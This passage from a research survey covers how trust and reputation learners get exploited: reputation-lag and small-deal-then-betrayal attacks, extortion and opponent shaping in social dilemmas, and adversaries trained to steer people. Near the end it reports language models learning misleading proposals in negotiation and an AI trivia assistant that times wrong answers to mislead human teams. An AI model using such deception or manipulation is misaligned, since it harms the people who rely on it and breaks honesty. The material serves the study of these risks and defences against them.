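A long record takes up storage, so TrustGuard can keep recent periods separately and average older ones in groups of 2, 4, 8 or more. Eight stored values then cover about 256 periods. In one test, a record of ten periods let a manipulator recover from 100 bad periods in 10 good ones. The longer record prevented this, but it also slows the recovery of a partner that has really reformed, since traces of its misconduct stay in the record for up to 256 periods.

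### Small honest deals before a large betrayal

A score that counts every transaction equally lets a manipulator earn trust through small sales and then cheat on a large one. If a seller completes nine honest sales of $10 and then takes $1,000 for goods it never sends, its beta score drops only from 0.91 to 0.83. Jøsang and Ismail mention a real attempt on eBay, where two of the three men selling a fake painting for $135,805 had good ratings, partly from earlier honest sales.

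Kerr and Cohen tested this *value-imbalance* attack and several others in a simulated market with 100 buyers. The market had 250 honest sellers, 250 that cheated at random half the time and 250 that used the attack being tested. Buyers paid in advance and learned after 14 days whether the seller had cheated. Honest sellers kept a quarter of the price as profit, while sellers who cheated kept all of it.

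They compared five systems. Buyers using Tran and Cohen's method relied only on their own experience. The beta system pooled all buyers' reports. TRAVOS used the same kind of calculation, but buyers consulted others only when they had too little experience of their own. The fourth system was a later model by Yu and Singh, and the fifth, Basic Trunits, limited what each seller could sell. These are the cheats' profits as a percentage of an honest seller's:

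| System | Cheating at random | Value imbalance | Reputation lag | Cheating under new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 139% | 5,573% |
| Beta | 63% | 126% | 59% | 229% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 74% | 310% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 270% | 263% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 101% | 292% |

Under four of the five systems, sellers who built a good record on small sales and cheated on large ones earned more than honest sellers. TRAVOS seemed the safest of the four against random cheating but did worst against this attack. Kerr and Cohen suggest that TRAVOS buyers with enough experience of a seller ignored other buyers' warnings and had to discover each change in the seller's behavior for themselves.

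Every buyer in the simulations reported honestly, which favoured the systems. The results come from single runs, although Kerr and Cohen say that they varied little between runs. The attackers used arbitrary settings, so a manipulator who tuned the attack might do better.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting transactions by value. If each $10 counts as one transaction, the betrayal lowers the example seller's score from 0.91 to 0.09. But an honest seller that fails to deliver one $1,000 order needs another $3,940 of good sales to return to 0.8. That takes four more orders of $1,000, or 394 orders of $10 if buyers no longer trust it with large ones.

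But weighting alone doesn't prevent the first large betrayal, because the score is still 0.91 when the buyer pays. The learner also has to compare the amount at risk with the amount of evidence behind the score. Basic Trunits does this by limiting each seller's credit. A seller needs enough *trust units* to cover the value of each sale, and the market operator holds those units until the buyer reports back. The seller gains additional units if the sale was honest and loses the held units if it wasn't.

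This made value imbalance unprofitable, but Kerr and Cohen identify several gaps. A seller with steady sales accumulates more units than it needs and can cheat with the surplus without losing any business. A seller about to leave the market can use its whole balance to cheat. New sellers need some units to start with, and the attackers repeatedly opened new accounts to collect them. Reducing the starting balance would limit this abuse, but honest newcomers would have to begin with smaller sales.

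### Cheating before the news arrives

A manipulator can also exploit the delay before a betrayal affects its score. Suppose a seller has 18 good transactions and a beta score of 0.95. If every betrayal counted immediately, the fourth would bring the score below 0.8. But if buyers need 14 days to discover a betrayal and the seller makes ten sales a day, the seller can cheat 140 times before the first betrayal lowers its score.

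In Kerr and Cohen's version of this *reputation-lag* attack, sellers behaved honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. The attack was clearly profitable against two systems and broke even against Basic Trunits. It failed against the beta system and TRAVOS, probably because buyers who shared their experiences had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to the new accounts.

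Sirur and Muller, in *The Reputation Lag Attack*, criticise this test because every sale had the same delay and reports then spread instantly. They also argue that cheating under new names was the same attack without the honest phase. In their own model, messages pass between users at random times, and each user judges the manipulator only by the good and bad actions that user has heard about.

Sirur and Muller prove that if users give old and new actions the same weight, the manipulator's best order is to cooperate first, then wait, and then cheat until users reject it. This order gives news of its good actions more time to spread and news of its bad actions less. They also prove that calculating exactly how many times the manipulator can cheat is NP-hard, even if it knows in advance when users will communicate.

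The simple order works well without that calculation. Sirur's thesis summary, also called *The Reputation Lag Attack*, reports later simulations in which this order outperformed all the other strategies tried. A fast enough manipulator reached the maximum number of betrayals by waiting only as long as news of one good deal took, on average, to spread. Pausing at random times made the attack less effective because news of earlier betrayals spread during the pauses. Choosing victims who were poorly connected to other users helped only a little. The most important factor was how quickly the manipulator could act compared with the rest of the network.

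Sirur therefore suggests limiting how fast a partner can act, or how many transactions it can have open at once. A strict speed limit would also affect an honest shop during a clearance sale. A cap on the total number of actions over a longer period would allow such bursts, but a manipulator could still hold back its betrayals and commit them in a well-timed burst. Another option is to discount old good actions, so that the manipulator's early cooperation loses value while it waits. A central record would speed up reports, but it couldn't help buyers who take a long time to notice poor quality.

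### Scores for AI agents

Several papers from 2026 consider similar scores for AI agents that hire or assist one another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the value-imbalance attack in this setting, where an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The paper proposes separate credentials for different kinds of work, along with spending caps and mandatory human or automated oversight for agents with little trust.

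A learner that keeps a separate score for each skill has little evidence about agents taking on unfamiliar work. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) studies scores for individual skills that borrow evidence from an agent's record in other skills. An adaptive rule for how much to borrow worked well with honest agents. Under attack, the rule was robust when skills were weakly correlated but made matters worse when they were strongly correlated, because the attacker exploited the correlation the rule relied on.

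*AgentReputation* (2026) proposes a broader design for agents that write and review software. It ties each reputation to the context in which the agent earned it and to how strictly someone verified the work, and uses both to decide which checks a new contribution needs. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that even when the score is accurate, a better reputation brings an agent more valuable work, which gives it more to lose by cheating but also more to gain from a single betrayal. The agent has less to lose if it can easily replace its identity.

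ERC-8004, a blockchain standard already in use, includes a public registry of feedback on AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) argues that a score can signal trust only if manipulating it costs more than the manipulator could gain. Outside services calculate the scores, and the registry's only built-in safeguard against false ratings is to block an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it. An owner could still submit ratings from another account, because nobody has yet built the system for judging reviewers that the standard's designers envisaged.

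## Trained agents in social dilemmas

Designers write the formulas behind reputation scores, whereas a trained agent learns its own rule, usually through *reinforcement learning*, in which it plays a game many times and shifts towards the moves that earned more. Such an agent can learn to adapt to its partners and to exploit partners that adapt. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even a very simple rule can exploit a learner.

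### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. In one of their examples, which uses Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the extorter looks only at the last round and cooperates with the probabilities below. The third column shows each probability minus the extorter's own move in that round, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

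| Who cooperated in the last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change | (Extorter's payoff − 1) − 3 × (learner's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extorter | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the learner | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the changes must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The last column is always 26 times the change, so it must average zero too. Therefore

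extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (learner's average − 1).

Since 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, the extorter gains three times as much from cooperation as the learner does. The learner can't alter the equation, but it can choose how much there is to divide. The next table assumes that the learner cooperates at random at a given rate. (Press and Dyson give the scores in the last row, and the others follow from the strategy.)

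| Learner cooperates | Extorter cooperates | Learner's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 14% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 29% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 46% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 64% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A learner that maximizes only its own score does best to cooperate every time, although the extorter still defects in more than a third of the rounds. Press and Dyson also simulated a learner that improved its strategy in small steps against an extorter with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the learner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points a round to the extorter's 3.94. They expected this to happen in general but did not prove it. The extorter can't raise the factor indefinitely, because the learner's best score falls towards 1 as the factor rises, which removes the learner's reason to cooperate.

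The learner can't escape the equation by using a longer memory or changing its strategy rapidly. Updating more slowly only delays the point at which it gives in. Like the bully in Chicken, the extorter can keep the same rule forever and even tell the learner what the rule is.

The learner can refuse to cooperate, which lowers its own score by 0.91 points a round and the extorter's by 2.73. If the extorter gives way and both then cooperate fully, the learner gets 3 points a round instead of 1.91, so it recovers the points lost in 100 rounds of refusal after 84 rounds of cooperation. But if the extorter never changes its strategy, the learner loses those points and gains nothing. Press and Dyson therefore compare the situation to an ultimatum game. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies, which don't give in, can foster fairness when the extorter is learning too.

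Extortion also does badly against itself. If two players both use the strategy above, each one's gain over 1 must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so they end up defecting and earn 1 each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) concludes that such strategies don't last in an evolving population, where opponents evolve to counteract them.

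### Training an agent to steer a learner

An agent can extort a partner by formula only in a game simple enough to have such a formula. *Opponent shaping* is a more general approach, in which researchers train an agent to influence how another agent learns. It began as an attempt to stop trained agents from defecting. Two ordinary reinforcement learners in the prisoner's dilemma usually settle on mutual defection, because each learns as if the other were a fixed part of its environment, without accounting for how its own moves affect what the other learns.

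Giving the agents a memory doesn't solve this. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained pairs of agents that remembered the last round and so could have learned tit for tat. When the researchers varied the temptation to defect, the agents reliably learned to cooperate only if defecting on a cooperator gained them nothing extra, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

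*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes an early method from 2018, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent predicts how the other agent will update after the next games and accounts for this in its own update. Two LOLA agents learned tit for tat. But the method requires knowledge of the other agent's learning rule, and it predicts only one update ahead.

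Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, removed both requirements by treating the other agent's whole learning process as one long game. The other agent updates after each episode, while the shaper tries to maximise its total reward over many episodes and so learns from experience how its play affects those updates. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* says it may seem surprising how often shaping leads to cooperation.

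*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) offers an explanation of how agents learn to cooperate. An agent that takes its partner's learning into account learns to extort a *naive* learner, one that adapts without considering its effect on the partner. When two such extorting agents train against each other, both move towards cooperation. An agent needs to train with both kinds of partner, because it learns to escape mutual defection against naive learners and to stop extorting against other extorting agents.

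### Learners that adapt within a game

These methods still needed a naive learner that updated often and a shaper that updated slowly. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) combined the two roles in one agent. Their agents are small neural networks that take in the whole history of a game. Such a network can adapt to what has happened in the current game without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is called *in-context learning*. Training changes the weights between batches of games, so each agent learns quickly within a game and slowly across games.

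The game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with these payoffs (the agent's comes first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. A fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves.

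Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and with their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which the network learns to predict how games will continue. To choose a move, a PPI agent simulates the next 15 rounds and is more likely to pick the move with the better predicted result. PPI training started with 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, followed by 30 phases with 20,000 new games each. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. The results cover ten training runs, each from a different random starting point.

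To find out why, Weis and colleagues took the process apart.

A PPI agent trained only against fixed strategies was then tested against particular ones. It identified each strategy during the game and switched to the best response. An agent that faces many possible partners has to do this to score well.

**A new agent extorts the learner.** Weis and colleagues froze the learner's weights, so that it could still adapt within a game but no longer improve between games, and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to draw the frozen learner into cooperating on unequal terms. With PPI, the extorter earned about 0.9 a round, more than its victim but slightly less than the 1 that each player gets from steady cooperation. With A2C, the extorter earned about 1.25. Its victim could have earned at most 0.5 a round, because a player that averages 1.25 must be defecting on a cooperator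 in at least a quarter of the rounds. Weis and colleagues can't say whether the PPI learner was harder to exploit or the A2C extorter had found a better attack. The A2C extorter's play was irregular and looked less like a standard extortion strategy.

Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within each game, each agent's attempt at extortion led the other to cooperate more, and training then reinforced that cooperation. The PPI and A2C pairs both moved towards cooperation, but some of the A2C pairs later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, and they ran only five seeds with A2C.

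Two trained extorters end up cooperating, while two players with Press and Dyson's fixed strategy end up defecting, because trained agents can respond to each other's incentives. Against an extorter with a factor of 3, a second extorter earns 1 a round under Axelrod's payoffs, while a player who always cooperates earns 1.91. Training against another extorter therefore moves an extorter towards cooperation. Neither can safely go back to exploiting the other, because the other still adapts and would cooperate less.

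Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up in two tests. In the first, they told each agent at the start of the game whether it faced another learning agent and, if not, the exact probabilities of the fixed strategy it faced. In the second, they removed the fixed strategies and trained the learning agents only against each other. In both tests, the agents ended up defecting against each other. Agents that knew their partner in advance did not need to learn during the game, and agents that trained only against each other had no reason to develop that ability, so their partners had no adaptation to exploit.

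The agents learned to cooperate with some partners but not all. Partway through training, they began games by trying to extort each other and cooperated more only later in the game. They defected heavily when they recognised a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate the way tit for tat does.

### Vulnerability on one side and on both

These results complicate the case against fast adaptation. The frozen learner did what its training rewarded, which made it easy to extort. But in the full experiment, the same weakness gave each agent a reason to cooperate, because an agent could profit by making cooperation worthwhile for its partner. It would have had no such reason if its partner could not be influenced.

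Cooperation emerged because both agents could adapt within the game and both kept learning between games, so the result doesn't show that a learner should accept being vulnerable. A manipulator that has finished learning, or that doesn't respond to pressure, is like Press and Dyson's extorter, which plays a fixed strategy. Only the learner is then harmed by being easy to steer. LAFF, the algorithm described earlier that enforces a fair division, protects its user better in this case because it punishes unfair terms even when accepting them would bring a higher payoff.

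The evidence is also limited because it comes from one small game. Each agent had two moves, saw its partner's moves perfectly and played for the same stakes in every round, so a partner couldn't save its defections for high stakes. Every game had 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues consider long enough for such small networks to play as if the game were endless. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a partner who plans a betrayal for the end. The agents also needed hundreds of thousands of games to become cooperative, but in practice a learner may have only one game with a manipulator.

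Weis and colleagues also did not train a new exploiter against the finished, cooperative agents. They had shown that a new agent could extort a learner trained only on fixed strategies, but the agents from the mixed training may or may not be harder to extort. This test would show whether mutual extortion produces agents that are safe to use or only agents that cooperate with each other. The paper proves that PPI training has stable end points under certain assumptions, but mutual defection could be one of them.

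They suggest that large language models, which already learn in context and train on very varied material, might become cooperative in the same way. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but their own networks were tiny by comparison and had learned only this game.

### Shaping by language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shaping with two copies of Gemma 2, a small open language model with about two billion parameters. Each copy chose its move by producing a single letter. The naive learner received the result of the last round and updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes, and it updated only after five episodes, by which time it had played against several versions of the learner.

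| Average points per round | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner did much worse than it would have under extortion. An extorted player always gets at least the payoff for mutual defection, which was 1 here, because otherwise it would do better to defect. This learner got a tenth of that. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that during training the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until it was exploiting the learner almost completely.

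The learner probably didn't recover because it had almost stopped defecting by the last stage. A reinforcement learner improves by comparing the results of different moves, so one that rarely defects gets little evidence that defection would now bring more reward. If so, the shaper first used the learner's readiness to adapt and then its failure to keep adapting. A learner that still occasionally tried both moves would get slightly less reward with honest partners but would be more likely to detect the change. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test this.

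The shaper still earned at least 3.95 a round against learners that started out less cooperative, with an initial chance of cooperating of about 75%, 50% or 25%. It had to reward the least cooperative ones with cooperation for longer before it could exploit them. Starting out less cooperative therefore delayed the exploitation but did little to prevent it. The running count of outcomes was not enough on its own, because an agent that had a similar count but trained in the ordinary way did not become an effective shaper.

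The same method can also help both sides. In Stag Hunt, the coordination game mentioned earlier, two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and a naive learner averaged 3.96 each. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that rewarded the shaper most for mutual cooperation, the naive learner's average rose from 1.00 to 2.86. Whether an easily steered learner gains or loses therefore depends on the shaper's goals. The experiment used one small model and games with two moves, and the agents couldn't talk to each other.

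Communication gives a manipulator more ways to influence a partner. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters to maximise its own reward in a negotiation game against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose weights stayed fixed. The smaller model learned to make misleading proposals, which the larger one accepted. A similar attack worked on GPT-5 nano. Both opponents ran with low reasoning effort, so the results may overstate how easily they can be fooled when they have more time to think.

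The researchers then trained an exploiter in the same way against an agent that had learned by *Advantage Alignment*, a simpler successor to LOLA, which encourages moves that benefit the partner when the past interaction has gone well for the agent and discourages them when it has gone badly. The agent had learned to behave much like tit for tat, and the exploiter couldn't get higher rewards from it. The study by Weis and colleagues lacked this kind of test. The result is encouraging evidence for reciprocity as a defence, though failing to find an attack in one course of training doesn't prove that none exists.

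### A record of what the partner has gained

Lerer and Peysakhovich built reciprocity into an agent instead of relying on it to emerge. Tit for tat is hard to apply in more complex games, where a player makes hundreds of small moves and none is labelled "cooperate" or "defect". In their game Coins, two players, each with their own colour, move around a grid of 25 squares collecting coins of both colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Their combined score is highest if each takes only coins of their own colour.

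Their method, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT), first trains two ways of playing. The cooperative one maximises the two players' combined score, and the defecting one results from ordinary selfish training. During a game, amTFT plays cooperatively and keeps a record of what its partner has gained by departing from cooperation. Whenever the partner makes an unexpected move, amTFT simulates the rest of the game with that move and with the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's expected score is the *debit*:

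debit = partner's expected score after its actual move − partner's expected score after the cooperative move.

The agent adds each debit to a running balance and cooperates while the balance is below a threshold *T*. Once the balance passes *T*, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then resets the balance to zero and cooperates again. A setting α, which must be above 1, determines how much larger the loss is than the gain.

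Here are the average scores in Coins. *Grim* is a version of grim trigger that counts as a defection any move that doesn't match its own definition of cooperation.

| Agent | Its score with a cooperator | Its score with a defector | What the partner gains by defecting instead of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | +41 |
| Always defects | 109 | 2 | +58 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | +59 |
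| amTFT | 69 | −14 | −33 |

Only amTFT made defection unprofitable for its partner. Two amTFT agents scored 63 each, close to the 68 of two unconditional cooperators, while two Grim agents scored 2. Grim failed because it treated every unfamiliar move as a betrayal, although there are many harmless ways to collect coins. amTFT avoided this mistake by measuring gains instead of comparing moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish agent against each fixed partner in Coins. It learned to exploit the unconditional cooperator but to cooperate with amTFT.

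The results were weaker in a version of the video game Pong where a player gained 1 point for scoring and lost 2 for conceding. In the summary figures, the partner's incentive to cooperate with amTFT was only 2.5 points, and in the full tournament, cooperators and defectors both averaged −4 against it. Lerer and Peysakhovich couldn't repeat the test with a new selfish learner in Pong because training was unstable.

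### Staying below the threshold

The threshold keeps amTFT from punishing honest partners over errors in the simulations. It also determines how much a manipulator can take without being punished. In Coins, a partner that takes a coin of the wrong colour gains about 1 point. The other player loses 2 points, plus the point it would have earned from that coin. The table below is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that honest partners play slightly differently from what amTFT expects, which adds a random error of about 0.2 points to the balance at each of 500 steps.

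| Threshold | Honest partners that amTFT punishes at least once | Most a manipulator can take unpunished | What this costs the amTFT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 25% | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 2–3% | 10 | 30 |
| 15 | less than 0.1% | 15 | 45 |

A manipulator would have to stop a little short of these amounts, since the same errors affect its own balance. It can use up the allowance only once per game, because amTFT's balance doesn't fade with time as a score with a forgetting factor does. amTFT also counts a large theft as a large debit, so small honest deals don't hide a big betrayal as they do in many reputation scores. But every new game starts with a balance of zero, so a partner that takes 10 points in each of 20 games gains 200 and never triggers a punishment.

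The record also counts what the partner gains, not what the amTFT agent loses, so a partner that does great harm for little gain stays below the threshold for a long time. As Lerer and Peysakhovich write the algorithm, moves that lose the partner points lower the balance, whether or not they help anyone. A partner that wants to do harm could waste its own points first and then take more coins before reaching the threshold.

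A partner that knows when the game will end can exceed the threshold in the last steps, when too few remain for the punishment to outweigh its gain. The proof that cooperation is the partner's best choice assumes that the partner always has enough to lose in the future, and it does not account for errors in the simulations.

amTFT also resumes cooperation automatically after a punishment, whereas tit for tat waits for the partner to cooperate first. A reformed partner therefore regains trust quickly, but one that hasn't reformed can exploit amTFT again after every punishment. This is why amTFT scored −14 against a constant defector, compared with 2 for an agent that always defects. The defector still did worse than it would have by cooperating, so a partner that responds to incentives would stop defecting. For partners that don't, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment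 so that the agent trusts again more cautiously, but they did not test this.

*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends tit for tat to trained agents in unequal positions, and to groups where help passes around a circle and an agent can't directly repay the one that helped it. Advantage Alignment agents instead learn to reciprocate without a programmed threshold. This leaves a manipulator with no published threshold to stay below, but users also can't look up how much such an agent will tolerate, so they have to find out by training exploiters against it.

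## Experiments with people

Experiments with people can measure exploitation directly if a program plays one side of the game. The experimenters know the program's exact rule, so they can measure how much a person gains by steering the program, or how much the program gains by steering a person.

### People who steer learning programs

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, set up a market game of 40 rounds. Two firms choose how much to produce at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price is 109 minus their combined output, but never below zero. In the Nash equilibrium, both produce 36 units and earn 1,296 a round. If one firm commits to producing 54 units, the other's best response is to produce 27. The first firm then earns 1,458 a round and the second 729.

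A subject ran one firm and a program ran the other, using one of five learning rules. Subjects knew that they faced a program with a fixed rule, but not which rule. In all, 681 people played at least once, most of them over the internet. These are the average outputs in the main internet version:

| Program | How it chooses its output | Subjects' average output | Program's average output |
|---|---|---|---|
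| Best response | Responds to the subject's last output | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Fictitious play | Responds to all the subject's past outputs, equally weighted | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Trial and error | Moves up or down by 4, and turns round if profit falls | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Favours outputs near those that have earned the most in total | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Imitation | Copies whichever firm earned more in the last round | 46.4 | 48.4 |

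Both firms make the same profit on each unit, so the firm that produces more earns more whenever the price is above cost. Subjects produced more and earned more than every program except the imitator.

Many subjects used what Dürsch and colleagues call *strategic teaching*, which means giving up profit now to change what the program does later. The simplest method was to produce a lot in every round until the program cut back, like the bully in Chicken. Of the people who faced the best-response program, 19% produced at least 50 units in almost every round of their first game, and 32% did in later games.

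On average, first-time players still earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit against best response, fictitious play, and trial and error. They finished ahead because the programs earned even less. People who played again did better, averaging more than the equilibrium profit against best response and fictitious play.

One subject beat the best-response program by repeating a cycle of four outputs. The table shows profits calculated from the rules of the game, without the small random errors that the experimenters added to the program's choices.

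| Round of the cycle | Subject's output | Program's output | Subject's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 2 | 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 3 | 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 4 | 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |
| Average | 68.5 | 19.8 | 1,520 | 421 |

The subject loses 108 points by flooding the market, but the program responds by producing nothing in the next round. The subject then cuts output step by step and makes large profits while the program recovers. The subject's comment afterwards was "tricked him". The subject averages 1,520 points, which is more than any constant output could earn against this program and within 2 points of the best possible cycle. The program averages about a third of its equilibrium profit.

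The best-response program can be manipulated this way because it reacts fully to a single round. Fictitious play is much harder to manipulate because it responds to the subject's average output. Suppose a subject has produced 36 units for ten rounds and then switches to 54. The best-response program drops to 27 in the following round. After ten rounds at 54, the subject's average is still only about 45, so the fictitious-play program produces 31 or 32. Fictitious play earned the most of the five programs, levelling off at just over 1,000 a round. Patient subjects still influenced it, but in a game of 40 rounds the delay helped it considerably.

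Nine of the ten highest-scoring players faced the reinforcement learning program, but their high scores were mostly luck. The program sometimes got stuck at a low output because that output had happened to be profitable early on. The top scorer averaged 2,117 a round against a program stuck at around 10 units. On average, first-time players earned less against reinforcement learning than against best response, fictitious play or trial and error.

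Dürsch and colleagues checked whether subjects were influencing the programs or just predicting them well. They simulated a player that was given the program's exact next output, including its random errors, but ignored how its own choices affected later rounds. Experienced subjects earned more than this player against best response, reinforcement learning and trial and error. They couldn't have predicted the programs better than the simulated player did, so they must have gained by influencing them (or, with reinforcement learning, partly by luck). They earned less than the simulated player against fictitious play, and much less against imitation.

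### Why the imitator was hard to exploit

A subject can get ahead of the imitator for only one round at a time. If the subject produces 54 while the imitator produces 36, the subject earns 972 and the imitator 648. The imitator then copies the 54, and both earn nothing. If the subject then cuts production to 36, the imitator earns 972 to the subject's 648 and has no reason to change.

This protects the imitator's position relative to its opponent but does little for its earnings. Both sides' profits fell over the course of the game, and subjects earned less than half of what they earned against best response, fictitious play or trial and error. Some learned from this, and 16% of repeat players opened with low outputs, compared with 1% of first-time players, apparently hoping that the imitator would copy them. But low output is unstable against this rule, because random errors can push output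 up but not down. If both firms produce 27 and an error takes the imitator to 30, it earns 1,530 to the subject's 1,377, so it keeps the higher output. If an error takes it below 27, it earns less than the subject and returns to 27.

Imitation is therefore a poor model for a learner meant to cooperate, even though it was the only one of the five rules that people failed to exploit. A program can also go wrong by reacting too little. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, people played two other games against reinforcement learning and a related algorithm. The programs detected exploitable play better than people did, but they adjusted too weakly to earn anything extra from it.

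### An adversary trained on a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) reversed the roles and trained programs to steer people. In one of their experiments, people played the investor in the ten-round trust game described earlier and could send up to 20 units a round.

Training an adversary directly on people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers trained it against a simulated investor. They recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that made random repayments, and trained a small neural network to predict how much an investor would send next. They then froze this network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. When the adversary played new people, it used the network to track how each person was likely to respond.

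In the original recordings, people generally sent more after getting back a larger share in the previous round. An adversary can use this habit for different ends. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two sides' total earnings equal. The first played against 209 people and the second against 155.

The profit-seeking adversary began with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If an investor sent very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75% of the tripled amount to encourage them. For example, if an investor sends 4 units and the adversary returns 9 of the resulting 12, the investor gains 5 units and the adversary gives up 9. If the investor later sends 16 and gets nothing back, the adversary collects 48. The simulated trustees of Hula and colleagues used much the same strategy, but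 they derived it by reasoning about the investor's beliefs, while this adversary learned it from data about what investors do.

It earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fairness-seeking adversary. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* reports that it earned roughly 260 to 300 units over the ten rounds in simulations against the network. It did slightly worse with real people. If an investor sent everything and the trustee always returned half, both would end with 300. So the adversary earned no more than a fair trustee could from a fully trusting investor, but it got that much from more cautious people while giving back less.

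The fairness-seeking adversary also began with generous repayments. Equal earnings required investors to send a reasonable amount, because an investor who sends less than 5 units stays ahead even if the trustee keeps everything. Once investments were around 10 units, the adversary returned about 30% of the tripled amount, which leaves each side with roughly 20. The gap between the two sides' earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments or the profit-seeking adversary. An investor who saw only the first generous repayments would have had little evidence of which adversary they faced.

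The experiment doesn't show how much the profit-seeking adversary gained from its model of people, because the researchers didn't compare it with a trustee that followed a simple script. Other studies use such scripts to measure how investors react to a change. In *Social Cognition and Friendships in Adolescents With Autistic-Like Experiences and Psychotic-Like Experiences*, a computer trustee behaves well for five rounds and then, in one condition, becomes untrustworthy. In *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning*, the trustees return the full investment in the first two trials before one of them turns selfish. A script like these might have earned much of the adversary's profit.

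Another of Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments gives better evidence that an adversary benefits from having a model of its victim. People repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary decided in advance which choices would earn a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both options, but it tried to make people prefer one of them. The 157 people who faced it chose that target option 70% of the time. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning. In simulations, each adversary got the kind of learner it was trained on to choose the target option more than 73% of the time. When the researchers swapped the opponents, so that each adversary had the wrong model of its victim, both lost most of their advantage. The figures fell to 55% for the adversary trained on people and 58% for the one trained on Q-learning, compared with the 50% expected without any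 influence.

### An AI teammate that misleads its team

People may also trust a program because it gives good advice. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues had 25 teams of three students play 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the members answered separately, saw the AI's answer, discussed the answers, and divided points among themselves and the AI according to whom they trusted. The team's score was the number of points given to correct answers, and the members learned the right answer straight away.

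For the first ten rounds, the AI was honest and right 75% of the time. In the last 15, it used a model of how the team's trust would change to choose when to give a wrong answer. For 12 teams, this model counted successes and failures much as the beta reputation score does, with weights fitted to the game. For the other 13, it was a neural network trained on how people had distributed their points. With either model, the AI had to weigh the damage from a wrong answer now against the loss of influence later.

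The teams facing the neural-network version scored significantly worse than they had in the honest rounds. Scores also fell with the simpler model, but that drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Teams learned to distrust the AI, and those facing the neural-network version gave its answers clearly fewer points as the 15 rounds went on. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came only after significant harm.

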